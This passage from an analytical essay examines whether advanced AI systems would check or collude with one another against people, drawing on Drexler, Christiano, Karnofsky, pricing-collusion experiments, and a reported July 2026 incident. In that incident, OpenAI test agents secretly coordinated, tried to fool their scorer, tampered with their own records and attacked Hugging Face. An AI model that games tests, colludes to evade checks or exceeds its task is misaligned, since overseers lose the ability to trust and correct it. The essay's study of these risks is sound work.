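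Shulman's side reasonably answers that an aligned adviser would count independence among its owner's goals. A country could then pay for spare factories, and a family could keep a field even if renting it out would earn more. Ngo also concedes that economic thinkers have had some big successes in forecasting AI, including its spread through society and the enormous investment in it. But advice to stay independent helps only people who can afford to follow it. The dispatcher has no savings or land, so even an adviser entirely devoted to her could do little to keep her independent.

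## Would many AI systems check one another or act together against people?

The dispatcher might not need her own AI system if the systems that work for everyone else checked one another. A bank's software could refuse to finance an illegal dump, an insurer's could report it, and a rival freight company's could tell the newspapers. This protection would fail if the systems all made the same mistake, or if cooperating with one another was easier for them than cooperating with people.

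### AI as a collection of services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) challenged the picture of advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. He expected developers to build an ever wider range of services, each with a bounded task, such as driving a particular car or designing a part. One of the services would be developing new services. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligent machine could, although none would need a long-term goal. His main example is translation. A good translation system needs some knowledge of chemistry, sport and human motives, but it uses this knowledge only to translate text.

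Drexler did not think such a world would be safe by default, and he warned of "enormous risks" if autonomous corporations applied the same broad knowledge to maximising profit without constraint. He also expected the services, taken together, to show some tendencies that people usually associate with ambition. For example, software survives by being useful, and it acquires resources by selling services or sometimes by fraud. Drexler compared these tendencies to those of an economy or an ecosystem, which can expand without a will. The production web expands similarly, so his model doesn't rule it out. He does dispute that many capable systems would naturally join in a common plan.

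### Using AI systems to check one another

A city that suspects an AI system of giving deceptive engineering advice about a bridge could ask four other AI systems to look for faults. The usual objection is that all five might collude, but Drexler thinks collusion would be fragile. It is easiest when the participants are few and similar, deal with one another repeatedly, and can see what the others do, and when a few refusals wouldn't stop it. It is easier still if they all know that these conditions hold.

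The city can instead use different systems, and it has ordinary reasons to do so. Different systems will suggest a better range of repairs, and any one critic can expose a bad proposal. The city can also have each system start every job without memories of the last one, and give it only the information it needs.

Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to join a deception and exposing it. If the systems decide independently, ten will all keep quiet 35 per cent of the time, and a hundred will do so about three times in 100,000. If they are copies that always make the same decision, they will all keep quiet 90 per cent of the time, however many there are.

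Honest mistakes work similarly. Five independent checkers that each miss 20 per cent of faults will together miss about one fault in 3,000. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, about one fault in ten will get past them, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot won't help the city catch those faults.

AI systems are likely to be similar to one another. Training an advanced model costs far more than running one, so most organisations will adapt an existing model instead of training their own. Developers that train their own have reason to copy a method that worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. If developers use one model to help build the next, its faults may carry over. Since 2019 the industry has mostly adapted a few large general models to many uses, which makes systems less diverse than if each service had its own model. If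 one of these models has a hidden flaw in its aims, every copy could share it, leaving none without the flaw to expose the others.

Adapting a model can change its behavior as well as its skills. A copy trained to sell insurance receives different feedback from one trained to audit insurers, so the two may act quite differently. Even identical copies may compete if they work for rival owners.

Drexler's strongest argument concerns a deliberately assembled panel of checkers, and nobody designs an entire economy that way. Firms will want AI systems that remember their customers, deal with the same suppliers every day and share information, but these features also make collusion easier.

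### Would property law protect people?

AI-run firms might protect people even if they don't try to check one another. A firm has an interest in stable property law because it needs its suppliers to honour their contracts and its factories to be safe from seizure. The same law would protect a farmer's field and a teacher's pension. If a court let a mining firm take the farmer's land, smaller AI-run firms might worry that their own property would be next.

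The earlier ownership example illustrates how strong this interest could be. In it, people held about 8 per cent of all capital after a century. If the AI-run firms had seized all of it, their holdings would have grown by under 9 per cent, which is less than they earned in an ordinary year. If the seizure had also made firms trust one another less, and so cut their growth from 10 per cent a year to 9, the gain would have disappeared in about nine years. Firms would have more reason to seize land, because they can't manufacture it.

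However, AI-run firms could agree on rules that protect one another and exclude people. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South enforced contracts between slaveholders while treating enslaved people as property. Many European colonies gave settlers secure titles to land they had taken from its inhabitants. These legal systems could be reliable for the people they protected because everyone knew who was excluded, and telling people from machines would be at least as easy. The rules might exclude people without mentioning them. For example, if owners lost their land unless they answered every legal challenge within a second, only AI-run firms would have secure titles.

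Excluding people would be harder while their property was mixed up with that of AI-run firms. It would mean cancelling people's shares in automated companies, their loans to those companies and the leases on land they rented out. Many AI-run firms would lose money and so have reason to object. Property law therefore protects people better while they still own a good part of the automated economy than after they have sold their share. Its protection also depends on enforcement, which software may be carrying out by then.

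### Good behaviour that lasts while it pays

Mutual checks would work only if most systems were loyal to people, or at least indifferent to a plot against them. Christiano's second story in *What failure looks like* gives a reason to doubt that they would be. Training tries out an enormous number of ways to behave and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well because doing its job is a good way to gain influence, so developers couldn't use the score alone to distinguish it from a system that does what they intended.

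Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worried that this could happen often, because influence is useful for many different goals while the intended goal is a narrow target. But since developers change a model gradually, it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Overall, he found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear unless developers prevented it.

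Using AI systems to detect others that seek influence would be difficult. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors also need to understand something that the systems they inspect do not. Once AI systems can outthink people, the inspectors must be AI systems too, and their training may have also made them seek influence.

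Such a system might behave well for years and then stop because rebellion has become more likely to succeed. Suppose it can expect 100 units of influence if it keeps doing its job. If it rebels alone, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting 500 units and will otherwise be shut down, so rebellion is worth only 5 units on average. In a crisis in which thousands of other systems are failing, its chance of success might rise to 60 per cent, and rebellion would then be worth 300 units.

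Every influence-seeking system would face the same change at about the same time, so they could all turn against people without communicating. Once people depended too heavily on automation to recover from its failure, a war or natural disaster might set this off, as in the cascade described earlier. Christiano also describes a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order that nobody carries out. To respond, they have to rely on the same automated institutions that failed to carry it out.

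People might get little warning. Christiano points out that if they catch small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay to reduce their dependence on AI. His argument also applies beyond today's training methods, because engineers who repeatedly adjust an automated company and keep the changes that perform best could select for influence-seeking in the same way.

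Each step is plausible, but the outcome depends on how common influence-seeking systems would be, which the argument does not establish. If one system in 10,000 seeks influence, the other 9,999 may be able to contain it, but if most systems seek influence and can recognise the same opportunity, adding more AI inspectors won't help much.

### The argument from numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, is about what would happen if AI systems did act together against people. Karnofsky considers systems that can do about as much as a skilled person working from a computer, and does not assume superintelligence.

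Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, Karnofsky estimates that its developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and their numbers might reach billions. These are rough figures based on a forecast of AI's computing needs, and Karnofsky simplified them further.

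A common objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so their systems would balance one another. Karnofsky replies that this balance wouldn't help if the systems had goals different from people's and were willing to cooperate. The total number and resources of AI systems would then matter more than how many owners they had.

But he asks readers to assume that willingness and leaves the reasons for it to other posts. His argument is therefore about how strong the systems would be if they acted together, and it gives little reason to think they would. Several hundred million copies with a million different owners would not automatically be on the same side, any more than several hundred million people would.

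The number of copies also matters for supervision, even without a revolt. If one person could properly supervise 100 copies, 300 million copies would need three million supervisors. A company would probably use AI for most of the checking instead, so it matters even more whether AI checkers are reliable.

### Four ways to fail together

AI systems can also cause harm together without a plan. The following cases are invented, apart from the general pattern of each.

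| Type | How it happens | Example | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate collusion** | Systems communicate and agree on something their owners or the law would forbid. | Bidding systems for five builders agree by message which builder will win each school contract. | Monitor or restrict their messages. |
| **Tacit coordination** | Systems adjust to one another's behaviour without an agreement. | Two car washes' pricing programs learn that every price cut leads the rival to cut too, so both keep prices high. | Have more sellers that use different programs. |
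| **Shared error** | Systems make the same mistake for the same reason. | Ten banks use one model that misjudges a new type of mortgage, and all of them approve bad loans. | Use independent models. |
| **Cascading failure** | One system's failure puts others in conditions they can't handle. | Grid software cuts off a port, the port's scheduling system stops, and automated lorries block the roads. | Keep spare capacity and people who can take over. |

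A remedy for one type may do nothing for another. A regulator who reads every message will not catch the car washes, because they don't send any. Ten banks with ten different models could still fail in a cascade if they had lent to one another.

### Experiments with sellers

Tacit coordination has the most experimental evidence. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple trial-and-error programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues then found that sellers run by large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) did the same without instructions to collude. Rewording their instructions did not eliminate the high prices.

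Suppose there are two car washes, and each wash costs $10 to provide. If both charge the competitive price of $20, each sells 20 washes a day and makes a $200 profit. If both charge $25, each sells 15 and makes $225. If one charges $20 while the other charges $25, the cheaper one sells 25 and makes $250, and the other makes $150.

A car wash that undercuts its rival therefore gains $25 on the first day, but loses $25 on every later day if the rival goes back to $20 permanently. As with the two firms that could threaten to give up human control, this threat deters the owner if they give each day at least half the weight of the day before. If the rival takes two days to notice, the threat works only if the owner gives each day at least 71 per cent of the weight of the day before. So high prices last best when sellers are patient and can quickly see what their rivals are charging.

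*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this reasoning with sellers run by DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. The sellers set prices repeatedly and saw their own sales and profits, but were not told how demand worked. The researchers varied the sellers' patience by instructing them to maximise profit over different periods, and varied how much of their rivals' past prices they could see.

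| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted seller | 10% |
| One seller with better market data than the other | 7% |
| Two patient sellers using models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Much of this supports Drexler. Collusion weakened when sellers had different aims or information, and it nearly disappeared when there were five sellers. Prices also stayed close to the competitive level when a language model faced one of the older trial-and-error programs. But groups of three sellers charged more than pairs did, although they took longer to settle on a price. A difference in model size also hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so a regulator could not rely on a mixture of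 stronger and weaker models to keep prices down.

Keppo and colleagues found that instructions to avoid collusion also affected the behaviour of GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Evidence from real markets is limited because firms have only recently started using language models to set prices. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues, who studied earlier pricing software and found that profit margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted it.

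Sellers can also coordinate by avoiding competition with one another. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and remembered previous rounds. The firms divided the markets by specialising in different products, without communicating directly. Something similar might happen to the farmer if three AI-run energy firms each learned not to compete for land in the others' districts. She would receive one low offer for her field, and a court would have no secret agreement to punish.

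In these experiments, though, the extra profit went to the sellers' notional owners, and human sellers collude too. Cooperating to keep a price high is also much simpler than cooperating to run a government. The experiments show that AI systems can settle on prices that harm customers without anyone asking them to, but they do not suggest that the systems were siding with other machines against people.

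### Teams that could not work together

Complicated joint work was difficult for AI systems until recently. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 200 records of AI agents working in teams to write software, solve mathematics problems and carry out tasks across several apps. In tests of six popular systems, failure rates ranged from 41 to 87 per cent, though the systems can't be ranked because they were given different tasks.

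About 42 per cent of the problems came from how people specified the task or the agents' roles, and 21 per cent from poor checking of the results. The remaining 37 per cent arose between the agents, which ignored one another's contributions, withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. Better role descriptions and changes to the teams' structure helped somewhat but did not make the teams reliable. Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone would not solve these problems, because even very capable people fail in badly designed organisations.

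The failure rates are out of date. They come from GPT-4o and Claude 3, released in 2024, and a much larger group of newer agents has since organised itself without anyone designing a team.

### The July 2026 incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days and reviewed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

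The agents seem to have mainly wanted to pass the test. Many had tasks they could not complete in the required way, and they looked for a general method of fooling the automatic scorer. The attack on Hugging Face was mostly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and many joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

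Systems under pressure to score well pursued the score in a way their developer had not wanted, and cooperated to make cheating look legitimate. This supports a weaker version of Christiano's worry about influence-seeking. It isn't clear evidence of influence-seeking itself, since passing a test is a narrow goal and the agents did not appear to seek lasting power.

The agents' cooperation was surprisingly organised. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. The agents developed conventions for claiming work, pausing it and vetoing changes to shared tools, though these sometimes broke down into conflict.

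Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. An agent working alone would have little use for such an experiment, because it would learn the result too late, but in a group of 1,000 the other 999 can use it. Wijk and colleagues think this often helped the group achieve things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. A group can therefore have dangerous capabilities that safety tests of its individual members would miss. The same could be true of commercial systems with complementary skills, such as one that designs factories, one that raises money and one that negotiates for land.

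The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. At least a fifth of those in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and they put a great deal of effort into trying to avoid this supposed check.

### Why so few agents held back

Collusion occurred among 1,200 agents, so large numbers alone were not enough to prevent it. Most of Drexler's other conditions favoured collusion. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, the agents could read one another's messages, and the attack did not need all of them to take part. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined, but the others carried on. Refusal would have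 been a stronger check if one agent's warning could have stopped the attack.

Nearly all the remaining 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a different OpenAI model, so cooperation was not limited to identical copies. Because both models came from the same developer, the incident does not show whether systems from rival companies would cooperate as readily.

The investigation also became an unplanned test of AI oversight, and the AI was not very reliable. The records were so long that the investigators say they could not have analysed them in the time available without AI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of it had joined the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They found no case of it lying but could not rule that out.

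### From one week to a whole economy

The group did not last long at full strength. By the morning of 12 July, many agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators identified. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, and activity fell sharply. A group that controlled part of an economy would have to keep control of money, land and electricity for years while its members were constantly replaced and people tried to stop it.

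The July agents also had an unusually easy bargaining problem, because they all wanted to fool the same scorer and one agent's success did not prevent another's. Commercial systems would often compete for the same customer or the same piece of land. The freight company's system might gain from a joint plan against people, but it could also gain by exposing the plan and taking its rivals' business. The pricing experiments involved at most five sellers, and neither they nor the July incident shows that large numbers of AI systems could resolve such conflicts for long.

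Still, July was probably not a freak event. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. One of its researchers said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily, though the investigation did not examine this. Companies have commercial reasons to want such training. A freight company's system is more useful if it works smoothly with the systems of ports, banks and warehouses, but it may then be just as willing to help when one of those systems asks for something that no person has approved.

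## Would people notice and reverse the loss of control?

The July attack had a start date, a victim that could complain, and agents that left records of their actions. A gradual loss of control would be much harder to spot. People would notice individual changes, such as an accountant losing her job to a program, but nobody could name the day people lost control of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people would respond too weakly or too late. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks a serious fight is more likely, perhaps before the most capable systems exist.

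### The missing resistance

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, criticises two accounts of gradual catastrophe, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh describes how manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other moderate harms from AI could accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. The freight company might lobby successfully for weaker rules, but its sacked dispatchers might also help elect a government that tightens them.

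Jedlička's objection is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss how governments and public opinion restrain companies, and they briefly consider revolt, though they expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain it. They disagree with Jedlička about how strong the resistance would be and whether it would come in time to succeed.

Jedlička expects it to come early, because people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail if enough customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, if a badly run company sacks 500 people and the public blames AI, people will be angry at AI companies, whatever the real cause.

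He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, which would be necessary for the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, so it may cope better with job losses. The Chinese Communist Party has the power to control how companies use AI. These differences could preserve examples of societies where people stayed in charge. But under strict control by a ruling party, only a few people would hold power.

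Some people would defend the AI systems. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists": AI companies' employees, their suppliers and others whose livelihoods depend on the industry. Others might join them out of affection. He cites a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children grew attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Other people may resist because they resent being watched or told what to do by machines. Jedlička does not predict which reaction would prevail.

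Jedlička calls the turning point a *social singularity*, an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, the hypothetical threshold beyond which AI transforms the world. The upheaval can happen even if AI never reaches that threshold. The response has to be strong enough to change how companies develop AI, how people use it or how governments control it, so protests and slow regulation don't count by themselves. People frightened by a prediction of runaway AI could then prevent it, making the prediction false. He accepts that people might also ignore the warnings.

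### Machine-breakers, printers and railways

Jedlička's best historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Both groups saw the threat to their livelihoods and organised against it, which is good evidence that people don't quietly accept displacement. But Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, so they are poor evidence that people can reverse it.

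The printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and probably contributed to the wars that followed. This shows that a technology can have violent consequences that nobody planned, but the people in those wars were mostly fighting over religion and power, not trying to regain control from printers.

His railway example partly supports the other side. In 1846 the British Parliament passed a law setting the gauge, or distance between the rails, for new lines. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge displace more than twenty others. Politics decided the outcome in both countries, as Jedlička argues. But once thousands of miles of track and all the trains fit one gauge, changing it becomes very expensive. Choices about AI could also be open early on and become hard to undo later.

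More recent resistance includes hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI training data, and strikes in the creative industries. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. They would also have more leverage than the Luddites if their employers still needed them.

The economic models described earlier suggest how long that leverage might last. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years, and machines take another two years to learn the last human tasks. During those two years, workers would be angry and could still stop production. That may be enough time for a general strike or an election, but it is short for a movement that has yet to form. Workers would have more time in a slower transition.

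Jedlička says his theory widens the range of plausible futures but is not a predictive model, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by those who escaped it. The fact that some societies recovered from earlier technological shocks doesn't prove that a society will recover from the next one.

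### Fifty small steps

Those who expect little resistance usually argue that each step towards disempowerment looks like an improvement. Suppose AI takes over 50 kinds of decision in turn, and each change gives a voter $200 a year. Each also takes away some of her influence, which she values more as she has less of it. She values the first loss at $10 a year, the second at $20 and the fiftieth at $500. The twentieth change leaves her no better or worse off, and every later one harms her. All 50 together give her $10,000 a year and take away influence she values at $12,750 a year.

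If she could see these costs and choose when to stop, she would stop at 20. Small steps can therefore trap people only if those people can't see the costs or can't refuse the steps.

People may not notice the loss of control, because their bank statements record their money but nothing records the influence they lose. Wages may rise for most of the transition, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model, and politicians will take credit for the growth. The warning signs that Moon and Boudreaux propose, such as how often officials override AI advice, would help only if somebody collected the figures and acted on them.

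Most of the 50 decisions also belong to somebody else. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of Hammer Co., whose owner doesn't want to sack anyone but has to buy robots once a competitor uses them to sell cheaper hammers. The sacked workers could blame her, the competitor, the customers or the robots' manufacturer, and each could fairly reply that refusing would have changed nothing. That leaves the workers without a clear target like the looms the Luddites broke.

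Governments face the same pressure. An army that relies on human decisions will be slower than an automated enemy, as CBS News points out. A country that holds back automation may also eventually have less money for defence than its rivals.

Politics may also be too slow. Elections every four years are a weak check on technology that changes every few months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

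Christiano told Filan that he expects people to make little effort to resist. But he was describing worlds in which alignment has failed, and he expects this partly because failure is more likely where people don't push back hard. He thought that very unhappy people would end up in violent conflict with the systems instead. He and Jedlička therefore agree that a fight is possible, although Christiano, who imagines machines running most of the important armies, thinks people would lose.

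### Visible crises and slow ones

People might also notice the gradual loss of control but never act on it. Sahoo calls this "policy myopia" and attributes it to visible crises, each of which draws money and experts away from less visible dangers.

Anyone who has watched a ministry deal with a flood will find this believable, but Sahoo's model can't show that it leads to disempowerment. The central equation is

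C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − α),

where C is people's capacity to contest AI recommendations, D is the share of decisions that they have delegated, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α is a further loss that applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. A government that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement therefore loses 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, and has about 6 per cent left after 15 years.

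Nothing in the equation can make capacity (C) rise, so a government that trained new analysts or took back decisions could at best keep its capacity from falling. Sahoo tries slower and faster rates of loss, finds that the point of no return ranges from 8 to 50 years away, and treats the fact that it always arrives as a sign of robustness. But any equation with losses and no gains will end the same way. If the government in the example also rebuilt 10 per cent of its original capacity every year, its capacity would settle at about 59 per cent of the original level instead of falling to zero. The equation excludes rebuilding from the start, although whether governments would rebuild is the important question.

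Sahoo also looks for the pattern in the American federal budget. By Sahoo's count, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. The figures are inconsistent, because Sahoo equates the $150 billion with about 86 per cent of federal spending, which was in the trillions. Even if the decline is real, it happened in one country, depends on how Sahoo sorted programmes into prevention and crisis response, and took place almost entirely without advanced AI.

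Policy myopia is a reasonable hypothesis with very little evidence behind it. Sahoo acknowledges that a model of smooth change can't represent revolutions or sudden regime shifts, which Jedlička expects.

### Costly to reverse or impossible to reverse

People who decided to take back control might no longer have the skills to do it. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, told CBS News that people who depend on AI systems may have nobody who can fix the systems when they fail, and would then have to rely on the systems to repair themselves.

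A country can usually recover lost skills, though doing so is expensive. Suppose a country has 100,000 accountants, stops training new ones, and loses a tenth of those who remain every year. After 30 years it has about 4,200. If each of them can train one new accountant a year, and the new ones then teach too, the country will have more than 100,000 again in five years. Real training takes longer and costs money, but the country can use its accounting software in the meantime. It would be in much more trouble if the last accountant had died, or if it no longer trusted the software.

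If people depend on AI systems for basic needs, a sudden reversal is dangerous. A city can't safely switch off the systems that run its water supply and only then start hiring engineers. It could replace them district by district over ten years, provided that the systems kept working and voters stayed patient. Jedlička mentions fossil fuels as a technology whose dangers became clear only after societies had come to rely on it. Replacing them has been slow and expensive, and the companies and workers who depend on them have resisted, but countries have still replaced some of them. An AI-loyalist bloc could similarly delay reversal without making it impossible.

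Automated enforcement could prevent people from reversing a loss of control. People can overcome the other obstacles with time and money as long as their decisions take effect, but an election or a court order achieves nothing if the police, the banks and the army ignore it. Christiano warned Filan that AI systems might seize the means by which people could have chosen to delegate to someone else. Enforcement software that obeyed the elected government would make reversal easier, because the government could use it against companies that refused to comply.

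People might also be able to reverse a loss of control but never do so. If taking back control would cost a country a tenth of its income, and its rivals would not do the same, every government might leave it to its successor. The people living under those governments could find this hard to tell from a permanent loss. But this kind of loss could end after a treaty, a change in public mood or a disaster, whereas people could not vote out a system that controlled the police.

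### Reactions in 2026

NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and 73 per cent thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society. A majority that included supporters of both parties wanted stricter regulation. These results suggest the public won't happily go along with AI, though people can express concern in a poll without being willing to act on it.

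In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company described a "real competitive cost" and did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The pause came two months after the attack on Hugging Face and followed other cases in which models seemed to evade human instructions.

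Anthropic's delay, by contrast, was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei denied that any particular incident was responsible (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The essay opens by arguing that the size of AI's risks depends on what people choose to do, which is close to Jedlička's view.

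The six-week delay is not long. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would need only another six to reach the point its old rate of progress would have taken it to. Amodei, according to WPXI, called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of that lead.

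Outsiders also cannot verify the delay because, as Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did change something in its schedule, since a false statement to investors carries legal risks.

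Neither company proposed to stop. Amodei called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that China limits what the United States can do alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. But he wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

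The Trump administration has preferred to let companies regulate themselves and race ahead. Trump has repeatedly said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." In November his party lost heavily in the midterm elections, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post about who will write the next rules. Shares in AI companies fell sharply because investors feared tighter control of data centres. This resembles the process Jedlička describes, since expectations moved a great deal of money before any law changed. But the election result does not show that people voted because of AI, and a banker who spoke to NDTV expected the data centres already under construction to keep progress on course until 2028.

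These reactions fall short of a social singularity. Companies have changed their timetables by weeks and investors have changed their forecasts, but by early December neither change had clearly redirected the technology. The new Congress might redirect it.

### Who responded to slow displacement?

Most of these measures concern sudden dangers. The mandatory tests that Amodei proposed in June would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A tax program that replaces 10,000 accountants could pass all of them. Delaying the next model wouldn't help much either if firms were still working out how to replace people with the last one.

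OpenAI came closer to addressing gradual loss of control in its 30 November statement, "People must remain in control of the future". The company warned that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, and proposed gradually loosening limits on how far AI may surpass people. That is a bigger concession than a promise of better alignment. But the limits would apply to superintelligence, so systems of intermediate capability could stay within them and still take over most paid work.

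A bill that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June would pause the construction of data centres until Congress passes protections against AI's dangers. It would slow displacement as well as sudden risks, because both depend on computing power. Data centres also give opponents of AI a visible target. The bill went to committee and has not become law.

Anthropic's June proposals addressed displacement directly. According to Axios, they included wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net. Wage insurance usually replaces part of the pay someone loses by having to take a worse-paid job, so it would protect a dispatcher's income but not her power to stop the lorries. Capital accounts could do more for her influence if they gave her voting shares. Congress would have to pass and fund these proposals.

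The clearest response to displacement came from Hollywood's screenwriters, whose union went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that limited how studios could use it. They acted before AI could write a good film, while the studios still needed them.

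## What do measurements of AI use show so far?

To judge how many people still have the kind of leverage the screenwriters had, researchers would need figures on how much control people have over companies and governments. Most published figures cover things that are easier to count.

Using AI, replacing workers with it, delegating decisions to it and losing the ability to overrule it are easy to confuse. If some of the freight company's 200 dispatchers ask a chatbot about road closures, the company is using AI. If it stops hiring and runs with 150 dispatchers, AI has replaced workers. If software chooses which lorry takes which load, the company has delegated decisions. If a dispatcher who spots a dangerous load can't stop it, because she has four seconds to object or because nobody can plan the routes without the software, people have lost the ability to overrule it. None of these has to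 lead to the next. A company can use AI in every office and dismiss nobody, or replace half its staff and still have a person approve every decision.

### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each firm gets the survey once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to the copy of the results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

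Older figures are not comparable because the bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it broadened the question to "any of its business functions". Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 per cent said yes to the old question in September 2025 and about 30 per cent said yes to the new one by February 2026. Much of that increase probably came from the change in wording. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name seems to have made little difference so far.

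Estimates of AI use also depend on who is surveyed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. The two findings are compatible, partly because employees sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it. Goldman Sachs found in August 2026 that 86 per cent of 2,473 small businesses used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). But the owners had all been through the bank's business training programme, and people who sign up for such courses are probably keener on new tools than most.

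Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. In the working paper's survey, they expected adoption to rise from 18 to 22 per cent within six months, and it was 21.8 per cent in late July. A Federal Reserve (2026) note found similar accuracy in the first half of 2025. Firms' plans may therefore give a few months' warning of wider use.

Wider use is weak evidence that AI has gained control, though. A bakery that asks a chatbot for a slogan and a bank whose software approves loans would both report using AI. Among the firms that used AI, 57 per cent did so in three or fewer parts of the business, most often sales and marketing.

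### Workers replaced

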